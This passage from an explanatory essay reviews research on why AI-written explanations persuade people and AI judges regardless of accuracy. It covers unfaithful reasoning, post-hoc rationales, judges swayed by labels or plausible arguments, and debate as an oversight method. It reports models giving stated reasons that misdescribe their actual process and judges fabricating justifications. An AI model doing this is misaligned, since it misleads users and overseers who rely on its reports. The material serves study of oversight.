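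The reasons a model gives for an answer may also have little to do with how it reached that answer. In the same research from March 2025, Anthropic's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One process in the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of evidence, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method.

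This was harmless because both methods give the right sum, but it is a bigger problem when a user supplies the answer. The same researchers gave the model a hard calculation along with a suggested result. In one case, they could see it working backwards from the suggestion to find intermediate steps that led to it. The written steps looked like an independent calculation but could not serve as a check on the suggestion. The question "Why does coffee raise blood pressure?" also contains its conclusion, and a model can work backwards from that to a physiological explanation.

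Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses this problem in models that explain people's choices. Suppose one program predicts what a shopper will buy, and a second writes a reason for the prediction. The pair could predict well and sound convincing even if the second program had no information about the shopper. Wang proposes comparing a model's reasons with those of a writer who knows only the outcome. If both are equally plausible, the plausibility of the model's reasons is no evidence that they are the real ones. Wang also cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the outcome of a person's choice, and the person gave convincing reasons for a choice they had not made.

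Stated reasons may sometimes affect an answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play survey respondents and answer questions about affordable housing, sometimes directly and sometimes after writing a brief explanation. The direct and explained answers differed in 20.6% to 35.3% of the comparisons, depending on the model. Each answer came from a separate run with some randomness, so a few of the differences would have appeared anyway. If writing a reason caused the other differences, the reason had some influence on the answer, but it could still be false.

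The two-step method that Yang and Shi tested is a newer example of the gap between a stated rule and actual behaviour. Sonnet was supposed to keep hypotheses it thought at least 55% likely. But when Yang and Shi separately asked it to rate every hypothesis, only 27% of those it kept met that standard, compared with 45% of those it discarded. The method worked, but apparently not in the way its instructions describe. Sonnet may also have judged the hypotheses differently when it saw thirty of them together.

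### Training the habit away

Pretraining alone probably doesn't determine how often models invent answers, because the leading models learn from similar text yet differ widely, and some model families have changed quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on 51%. GPT-6 Astra's share of correct answers also rose by 4 percentage points, so it had not simply become more reluctant to answer. Claude's rate of rejecting nonsense on BullshitBench roughly doubled between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

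Google's models improved in a different way. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had a guessing rate of 15% on an earlier version of the questions, the lowest of any leading model at the time, but answered 5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon may have declined to answer some questions that it could have got right. A month later, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the newer questions correctly than Argon, and its guessing rate was only 7 points higher, at 11% compared with 4%.

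Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the leading models scored only slightly above zero when the test began in November 2025, giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones. By the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that were easy for most models.

These changes suggest that developers can train the habit away, but the published scores do not show how. Developers may have rewarded models for admitting ignorance, trained them on questions with false premises, or changed something else that happened to help. The clearest case with a known cause is still Tulu 3, which corrected more misinformation after training on false premises from other fields.

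Developers can also lose some of this improvement from one release to the next. On the same version of the questions, GPT-6 Astra guessed 50% of the time in October and GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time in November, even though the newer model is more capable overall. Models therefore do not stop guessing just because they become more capable.

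## Why do people and AI judges believe explanations that are wrong?

Psychologists studied what makes explanations convincing long before language models could write them, and their results help explain why readers often overlook a false or missing step. Researchers have since run similar experiments with model-written explanations, using both people and other models as readers.

### How well people think they understand

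In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. Each person then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Psychologists call this the "illusion of explanatory depth", and have also found it in experts and children.

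People who overrate their understanding of blood pressure probably also overrate their ability to notice a missing step in a model's explanation. An explanation of caffeine and adenosine receptors can seem complete to them because they don't know what a complete one would contain.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the illusion. They had assumed that trying to explain a zip shows people what they don't know about zips. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people who tried to explain a zip also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain something may simply make people more modest about everything. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may arise partly because people feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or get from an AI.

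### Detail that satisfies without explaining

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant science makes an explanation more satisfying. They described 18 psychological findings and gave each one either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. They also wrote versions of both that included irrelevant neuroscience.

For example, one finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble seeing things from someone else's point of view. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge than their own, which only restates the finding. The irrelevant neuroscience was that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe involved in self-knowledge.

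*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. All three groups (81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts) preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts found the good explanations less satisfying with neuroscience added.

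Väth and colleagues also ran two studies. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 German biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the finding about knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged about zero either way. Adding neuroscience therefore did not raise these students' ratings, at least for this example. The averages varied a lot from year to year and stabilized only after about 400 students, which is a reason for caution about the original study's sample of 22.

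Their second study tested all 18 findings on 430 people online. Neuroscience raised the ratings from people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. Väth and colleagues also cite a review of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect on people without training. So the effect is probably real but small, and it depends on the example.

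Words alone seem to be enough to produce the effect. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* found little evidence that pictures of brains are especially persuasive, and pointed out that Weisberg's experiment had used none. The extra length of the text doesn't fully account for the effect either. In several sciences, people prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, even when these are irrelevant. A model's account of receptors and enzymes has this appeal too, though its details are usually more relevant than the frontal lobe was in Weisberg's experiment.

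*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that satisfaction with an explanation often has little connection with its accuracy. People also tend to prefer explanations that are longer, have more causes, or give the phenomenon a label that explains nothing. But each extra cause makes the whole explanation less likely to be true.

### Explaining a claim makes it harder to give up

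In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies of firefighters. Some participants got cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others got cases suggesting that they make worse ones. Some participants then wrote an explanation of the relationship. Either direction is easy to explain, since a bold firefighter might act faster and a cautious one might avoid needless danger.

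The experimenters then told participants that the case studies were made up. People still tended to believe in the relationship their cases had suggested, and writing an explanation strengthened this tendency. The explanation had never depended on the details of the two cases, so it seemed just as sensible without them.

People may believe an explanation without any evidence. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, describes a 1977 experiment in which explaining how an event might come about in a person's life made people think it more likely to happen. Anderson and New suggest in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance* that people judge a claim partly by how easily they can think of causal arguments for and against it.

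The people in these experiments wrote their own explanations, and reading one from a model may have a weaker effect. Still, a user who asks why coffee raises blood pressure, and later learns that it has no lasting effect on blood pressure, will probably remember the explanation about adenosine. Anderson's later study, *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, examined a possible remedy, asking people to explain why the opposite might be true. A two-sided explanation from a model gives readers both sets of reasons without requiring them to think of the reasons themselves.

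### Longer explanations and higher confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much readers trust explanations written by models. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The main experiments had 301 participants, most of them not experts in the subjects. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now several generations old, and they answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly.

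People overestimated how often the models were right. Steyvers and colleagues also calculated the models' internal confidence from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, and this measure separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. The explanations therefore left out useful information in the models about which answers were likely to be wrong.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

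Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose them to cover a wide range of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than a random sample would have. People who assumed the model would do as well as usual would therefore have overestimated its accuracy. But the choice of questions cannot explain why longer explanations increased people's confidence.

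### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of links to sources. They had 308 people answer eight difficult factual questions each, with help from an imaginary AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

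Kim and colleagues got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct. ChatGPT gave an explanation for all 12 wrong answers, even though the question had a false premise in those cases. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column shows the likelihood ratio of a reader's agreement, which is the rate of agreement with right answers divided by the rate of agreement with wrong ones.

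| What Theta supplied | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Two of the ratios are below 1, which means people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is mostly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers looked more plausible from the start. The differences between the rows are more informative than the ratios themselves.

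Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid much of this benefit, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

People also rated how well Theta justified each answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When there was an explanation but no sources, the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so in this experiment, seeming well justified was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Explanations also made people less curious. People wanted to ask a follow-up question about roughly two-thirds of the answers that had neither sources nor an explanation, but about only 28% of those with an explanation.

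Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanations were contradictory, compared with 83.3% when they were consistent. This comparison includes only three questions with contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Looking for contradictions would not have helped readers judge either coffee story, since both are consistent.

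The benefit of sources also has limits. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source a model cites.

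### What a reader's acceptance is worth

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared five ways of presenting answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem themselves.

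Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 payment, so they had some reason to read carefully.

The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the long text R1 wrote to work through the problem before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation that another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was right. The fifth read a two-sided explanation that argued both for and against it.

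Because half of the answers were right, the likelihood ratio of a reader's acceptance equals the share of accepted answers that were right divided by the share that were wrong. With a two-sided explanation, 59.1% of accepted answers were right, so the ratio was 59.1 ÷ 40.9, or about 1.44.

| What the group saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were right | Likelihood ratio |
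|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.3% | 1.14 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 55.4% | 1.24 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 1.28 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 57.9% | 1.38 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 1.44 |

Dividing the second column by the third gives slightly different ratios, but none differs by more than about 0.05. All the ratios are low. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, acceptance by a reader like these raises that chance to 11% if the reader saw no explanation and to 14% if the reader saw a two-sided one.

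Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups, so the explanations seem to have given people at least a little useful information. The researchers nevertheless conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and say that these significantly increased false trust. In a footnote, they attribute the 47.3% figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so knowledge should have been about equally limited in every group.

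Their claim about persuasion has more support. People who read a one-sided explanation accepted about 14 percentage points more of the right answers and 4 points more of the wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so "not informative" is a poor description of them. People judged correctly 60.4% of the time with either a reasoning trace or a two-sided explanation.

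In Palod and colleagues' figures, both the two-sided explanation and the summary led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, although the researchers say only the two-sided explanation did. The summary's effects were smaller. The two-sided explanation is a promising format because it had the best ratio and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers.

The experiment was too small to rank the formats with confidence. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If we treat these judgements as independent, the margin of error runs from about 1.1 to 1.9 for the two-sided ratio and from about 0.9 to 1.4 for the answer alone. Judgements by the same person are probably related, so the real margins may be wider.

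Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found one-sided explanations helpful most often (83.0%) and reasoning traces least often (56.5%), even though another model wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered. The reported rates imply that people found one-sided explanations helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for reasoning traces. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a good impression of an explanation written to support an answer was almost no evidence that the answer was right.

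### Where expertise protects the reader

Experts resist irrelevant detail from their own field. In Väth and colleagues' online study, neuroscience experts gave lower ratings to bad explanations that included irrelevant neuroscience than to bad explanations without it. But the experts were not clearly better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some gave two or three points out of three to a bad explanation that only repeated the finding. In an earlier study that Väth and colleagues cite, experts did better, rating good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66 on average. Experts can also overestimate their knowledge of their own subject, and may miss an error because they feel sure they would have noticed it.

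Knowing the answer independently protects people more directly. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem, and those who said they knew the answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's. When no explanation was shown, 80.0% of their judgements were correct, compared with 46.7% for people who said they could not solve the problem.

Among people who could not solve the problem, the share of correct judgements rose to 56.7% with a two-sided explanation and 58.9% with a reasoning trace. Among those who said they knew the answer, it dropped to 61.5% and 63.6%. These people were a minority of an already small sample, so the drop could be due to chance. But an argument against a right answer, or a long and confusing trace, may have made some of them doubt what they knew.

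Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found something similar for common sense, a subject in which nearly everyone is an expert. They took 100 everyday questions, half of them about social situations, and used one right and one wrong answer to each. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer (for example, that a bedroom is quiet and private) and one against it (that people often share bedrooms). The researchers collected 3,000 plausibility ratings of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared them with earlier ratings made without any argument.

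The arguments made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even when they read both sides. Without an argument, people rated the right answers to the social questions about 1.8 points higher than the wrong ones. This gap fell to 1.0 with an argument in favour, 0.9 with an argument against, and 1.0 with both. On the other questions, it fell from 1.9 points to 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 respectively.

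Arguments for an answer raised its rating by nearly half a point when it was wrong, but lowered its rating when it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious thing is plausible, readers start to wonder whether it is only plausible. People would have done better to trust their first judgement. Two-sided explanations may therefore help readers who know too little to judge an answer but hinder those who already know enough.

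### AI judges that lower the bar

Palta and colleagues repeated their experiment with 17 language models as judges. Arguments in favour of an answer raised the models' average ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points for wrong answers and by 0.25 to 0.4 for right ones. Right answers gained less partly because they were already closer to the top of the scale. Models from other companies also rated wrong answers higher after reading the arguments, which GPT-4o had written, so a preference for text from a model's own family cannot fully explain the effect.

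The image experiment in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* shows more clearly how an explanation affects an AI judge. It tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Each judge assessed the same answers with and without a supporting explanation. Nothing else changed, so any difference in the verdicts came from the explanation or from chance.

Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with a plain explanation and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with a plain explanation compared with 23.3% without one.

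These rates could fall because the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they became readier to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two:

ability to tell them apart = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

strictness = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

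Here, z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Applied to the average rates, the first formula gives 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain ones, so the judges' ability hardly changed. The second formula's result falls from −0.46 to −0.84, which means they became much less strict. The researchers found the same pattern when they analysed each judge separately.

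Based on the average rates, judges who saw no explanation were 1.33 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 76.7 ÷ 57.6). With a plain explanation, the ratio was 1.24. Judges were 1.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one when they saw no explanation, and about 2.4 times as likely when they saw one, because a judge that rejects an answer despite a good argument for it probably has a stronger reason. An overseer who uses only the accepted answers is therefore worse off if the judge sees explanations.

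The judges' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because they also accepted more of the right answers. A company that used such judges to test a new model could therefore be satisfied with their accuracy while overestimating how often the model is right.

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. The researchers had a model write arguments using 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and appeals packed with information. These arguments lowered rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for the plain explanation. Three models, including the one that wrote the arguments, rated how much persuasive language each argument contained. These ratings did not correlate with how much the arguments swayed the judges.

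The effect depended on whether the text supported the particular answer. Generic text in the form of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The judges were apparently reading the explanations for content and being misled by it. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the answer 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after generic text.

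Being able to answer a question only partly protected the judges from persuasive arguments for a wrong answer. The researchers paired easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, with deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive arguments lowered the rate at which the judges rejected these answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of these questions correctly when asked directly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 percentage points.

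The judges differed widely. Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points among the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points in four of the six commercial ones, but it rose in the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro's acceptance was worth about 2.4 without an explanation and 2.8 with a plain one, so an overseer who used it would have had no reason to hide the explanations. These two exceptions suggest that the weakness is not inevitable, although GPT-5.6 Luna did become more accepting when the researchers tested it on a second set of images. The companies that make the two models have since released newer ones.

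The researchers tried to protect ten of the judges from persuasive arguments by changing their instructions. Telling them to judge conservatively increased their rate of rejecting wrong answers by 25% compared with facing persuasive arguments without that instruction. Telling them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but lowered another's by one point, so an overseer would need to test it on the specific judge being used.

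### Judges that explain their own verdicts

An overseer might hope to catch an AI judge's mistakes by reading the reasons it often gives for its verdicts. In Bao and colleagues' study, AI judges found nearly every hypothesis acceptable. Written reasons for those ratings would not have helped if the judges had made them up to match the ratings. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges do this.

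Researchers asked models to compare two summaries of the same document, one written by a language model and one made by an older program that picks out existing sentences. They then changed only the labels showing where each summary came from. Sometimes the labels were correct, sometimes they were swapped, and sometimes they were meaningless official-looking badges. A judge that relied on the text should have given the same verdict and much the same reasons each time.

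Both the judges' verdicts and their reasons shifted towards the labels. Tapwal and colleagues also checked the reasons when swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, since a judge could reach the same verdict and still change its reasons to suit the label. An overseer who read only one version would see what looked like a careful comparison, with no sign that a different label would have produced different praise. Cues of length and confidence also swayed the judges, even when the two summaries were identical.

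In their most successful remedy, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the document. It cannot edit these notes later. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, and finally ranks them. This made the verdicts and reasons depend much less on the labels. Asking a judge to reason through the same four qualities before deciding offers less protection, because the judge can still adjust its reasons to suit the summary it will prefer. Fixed notes prevent that, but they can be wrong if the judge misreads the document.

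## What should be asked of a model's explanation before it is believed?

A reader who simply rereads an explanation has little chance of catching its errors, because false explanations read about as well as true ones and often go wrong in a step they leave out. A useful check brings in something from outside the text. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the best kind of check an "oracle", meaning an independent verifier that a fake cannot cheaply pass. Few claims about health, prices or bridges have one, but a reader can ask seven questions, each of which guards against a mistake that people or models have already made:

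1. Does the effect exist?
2. Can the model explain the opposite equally well?
3. How many false claims from the same field does the model explain?
4. Does each step have a source that reports an observation?
5. Does the evidence reach the outcome that matters, or stop at a surrogate outcome?
6. How many explanations did somebody generate before choosing this one?
7. What does the explanation predict that a rival explanation does not?

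### Ask whether before asking why

In the tests with false premises, models often explained effects that do not exist, because the questions assumed they did. The coffee drinker should therefore first check studies that tracked blood pressure over months or years to see whether daily coffee has any lasting effect on it, since there may be no effect to explain.

The question's wording should stay neutral even when the model has real data. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested models on datasets whose true effects the researchers knew. Prompts that encouraged a finding of no effect pulled the models' estimates towards zero, and prompts that encouraged a positive finding usually inflated them. The models that were most accurate with neutral wording generally shifted their estimates the most, so a more capable model may not make up for a leading question.

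Asking a neutral question takes seconds, but finding good studies takes longer, and for a new supplement there may be none. A correlation can also be real without being causal, as the early hormone studies showed. Parkkinen and colleagues add that an explanation has to account for the size of an effect as well as its direction, because a mechanism that works in only a few people cannot explain a large difference across a whole population.

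### Ask for the opposite

If a model convincingly explains both why coffee raises blood pressure and why coffee lowers it, at least one of the claims it explained is false. Even a reader who doesn't know which one can conclude that the model's explanations of this subject are weak evidence.

However, the second explanation is not evidence against the original claim. The claim that coffee lowers blood pressure is false whether coffee raises it or has no effect, and a model that explains most false claims would explain this one in either case. The reader should discount the first explanation and go back to whatever they believed before reading it.

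Comparing a model's explanations for competing answers is more informative when one is clearly weaker. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue better for positions they already favour, so the stronger explanation may indicate which answer the model would have given to a neutral question. That answer could still be wrong, and asking the neutral question is a quicker way to get it.

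Researchers have tested a fuller version of this check, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. They usually compare debate with a single-adviser setup, in which one model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the single-adviser setup, so the comparison is relevant to ordinary chatbot use.

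Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser, and 60% without help. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions. The advisers had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so they were less reliable than a chatbot that is usually right.

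Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) removed this handicap in some tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. AI judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so being convinced had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The judges accepted wrong choices less often in debates than with a single adviser. But when they had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better after hearing a debate than when they answered the question alone.

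The single adviser also did badly when the judges were people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after getting help from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The published results imply that people ended up agreeing with the adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a ratio of only 1.3. People who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser argued against it.

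Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed, from 51.25% to 48.75%. The percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in their final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started lower, which gave it more room to improve. Still, both human studies found a gain from debate and none from the adviser.

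The results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had groups of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In groups of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, and judges in a wrong minority only 8.6%. When the groups contained different models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, and judges in a wrong minority 27.8%. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore ask a different model rather than the same one.

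A full debate may not be necessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming and logic problems and let the second model agree or disagree with the proposed answer. This helped the judge in three of five model pairings, mainly by stopping it from endorsing wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable benefit.

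A user can ask a capable model from another company what is wrong with an explanation, then check the objections, which takes a few minutes each. But the model sometimes invents problems, and an explanation that argues both sides can make readers doubt a right answer they already knew.

### Try it on claims already known to be false

A pair of opposite questions gives only one test case. A hospital that wanted to rely on a model's explanations could mix treatments that good trials have shown to be useless with treatments that work. It could then ask about all of them in the same words and count the convincing explanations in each group. Hu and colleagues ran a similar test when they gave GPT-4 random groups of genes alongside real ones.

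Altering real findings is a quick way to produce false claims. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), an AI model rewrote each published conclusion in two ways. If a study had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, one rewrite stated that they increase it and the other that the two are unrelated. A second model then had to pick out the real finding. The same claims could be used to test how readily a model explains the false versions.

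The model may have read the original study, though, in which case the test partly measures its memory. Well-known false claims have the same weakness. A model that refuses to explain why hormone therapy protects the heart has probably read about the trial that found it doesn't, and might still explain an equally false claim about an obscure supplement. Obscure false claims make a better test but are harder to find, because few good trials have tested them.

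A small test also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model explains none of 20 false claims, the share of false claims it would explain could still be as high as about 14%. To show that the share is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 false claims, and the model would have to decline to explain every one. But anyone who uses the same model for the same kind of question can reuse the result.

Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that the test must copy the whole procedure. If users normally ask five times and keep the best answer, the tester must do the same with the false claims, or the rate will come out too low. The result holds only for the kind of false claim tested. In some fields nobody can build a clean test, because the features that make a case convincing are effects of its being true, so neither can be removed without the other.

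### Follow the steps to an observation, and then to the outcome

A source supports a step in an explanation only if it reports that somebody observed that step. A review that repeats the step, or a second model that agrees with it, adds little. Some AI systems now attach each claim to a passage from a retrieved paper, and *Science at LLM Speed* describes one whose citations became substantially more accurate as a result. But the essay warns that people can misunderstand a real paper, cite it out of context, or use it to support a larger claim than its experiment does. The reader therefore has to open the paper and check what the researchers measured, and in whom.

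Experiments on cells in a dish are often the easiest to interpret, but the cells are much less like a patient than a trial participant is. Agreement between different methods is more reassuring than repeated results from one method, which can repeat the same error. Checking a seven-step explanation this way might take a day, and it does not reveal missing steps. Howick's requirement to allow for opposing mechanisms is the best protection against missing steps. For example, a reader who has confirmed that caffeine tightens the arteries should also look up what happens after several weeks of drinking it.

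The most important source to ask for is a study that measures the final outcome. Parkkinen and colleagues classify studies by what they measure, so a trial showing that a drug suppresses extra heartbeats counts as evidence about one step of the mechanism, not about deaths. Pluralists rate a causal claim no higher than the weaker of the evidence for the correlation and the evidence for the mechanism, so good evidence about the steps can't replace missing evidence about the outcome.

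This is by far the most expensive check, since a trial that waits for heart attacks or deaths may need thousands of patients and several years. The trial can also be too small to detect a rare side effect, or its participants too narrowly selected for the results to apply to the person asking. Sometimes a trial would be unethical because it would deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen. Parkkinen and colleagues think examining the evidence for a mechanism is especially important in such cases, and where trials conflict. They also point out that using this evidence alongside studies of people can lead to earlier restrictions on a carcinogen.

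### Keep a record of the attempts

An answer picked as the best of many loses most of its value as evidence. Khan and colleagues had each adviser write several arguments and had another model pick the most persuasive. Judges became less accurate as the number of arguments grew, because selection helped wrong advisers more than right ones. In debates, where both sides could choose their best arguments, judges became more accurate.

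A researcher can also make several attempts by switching models. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed a study in which some students received lessons in argumentative writing. Different language models scored the students' essays, and the estimated benefit of the lessons depended substantially on which model did the scoring. A model's overall agreement with human markers did not reliably predict how much it would distort the result. A researcher who tried several models and reported only one could therefore reach a preferred conclusion without changing any data.

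Keeping a record takes almost no effort. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend saving every attempt along with the rule for choosing among them. They treat the count as a minimum, because nobody can list all the further attempts a person might have made if the first had been disappointing. The record depends on honesty, and an author who reports twenty attempts may look worse to a reviewer than one who made twenty and reported one. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore want journals to stop treating disclosure as a fault. A reader who gets an explanation second-hand, without a record, should assume that somebody selected it.

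### Ask what would prove it wrong

The timing hypothesis about hormones shows how easily people can adjust a mechanism to fit a result they already know. A prediction made beforehand is harder to adjust, and it is most useful when a rival explanation predicts something different. Suppose coffee drinkers have higher blood pressure, which could be due to caffeine or to their smoking more. Among people who have never smoked, the difference should remain if caffeine is responsible and disappear if smoking is.

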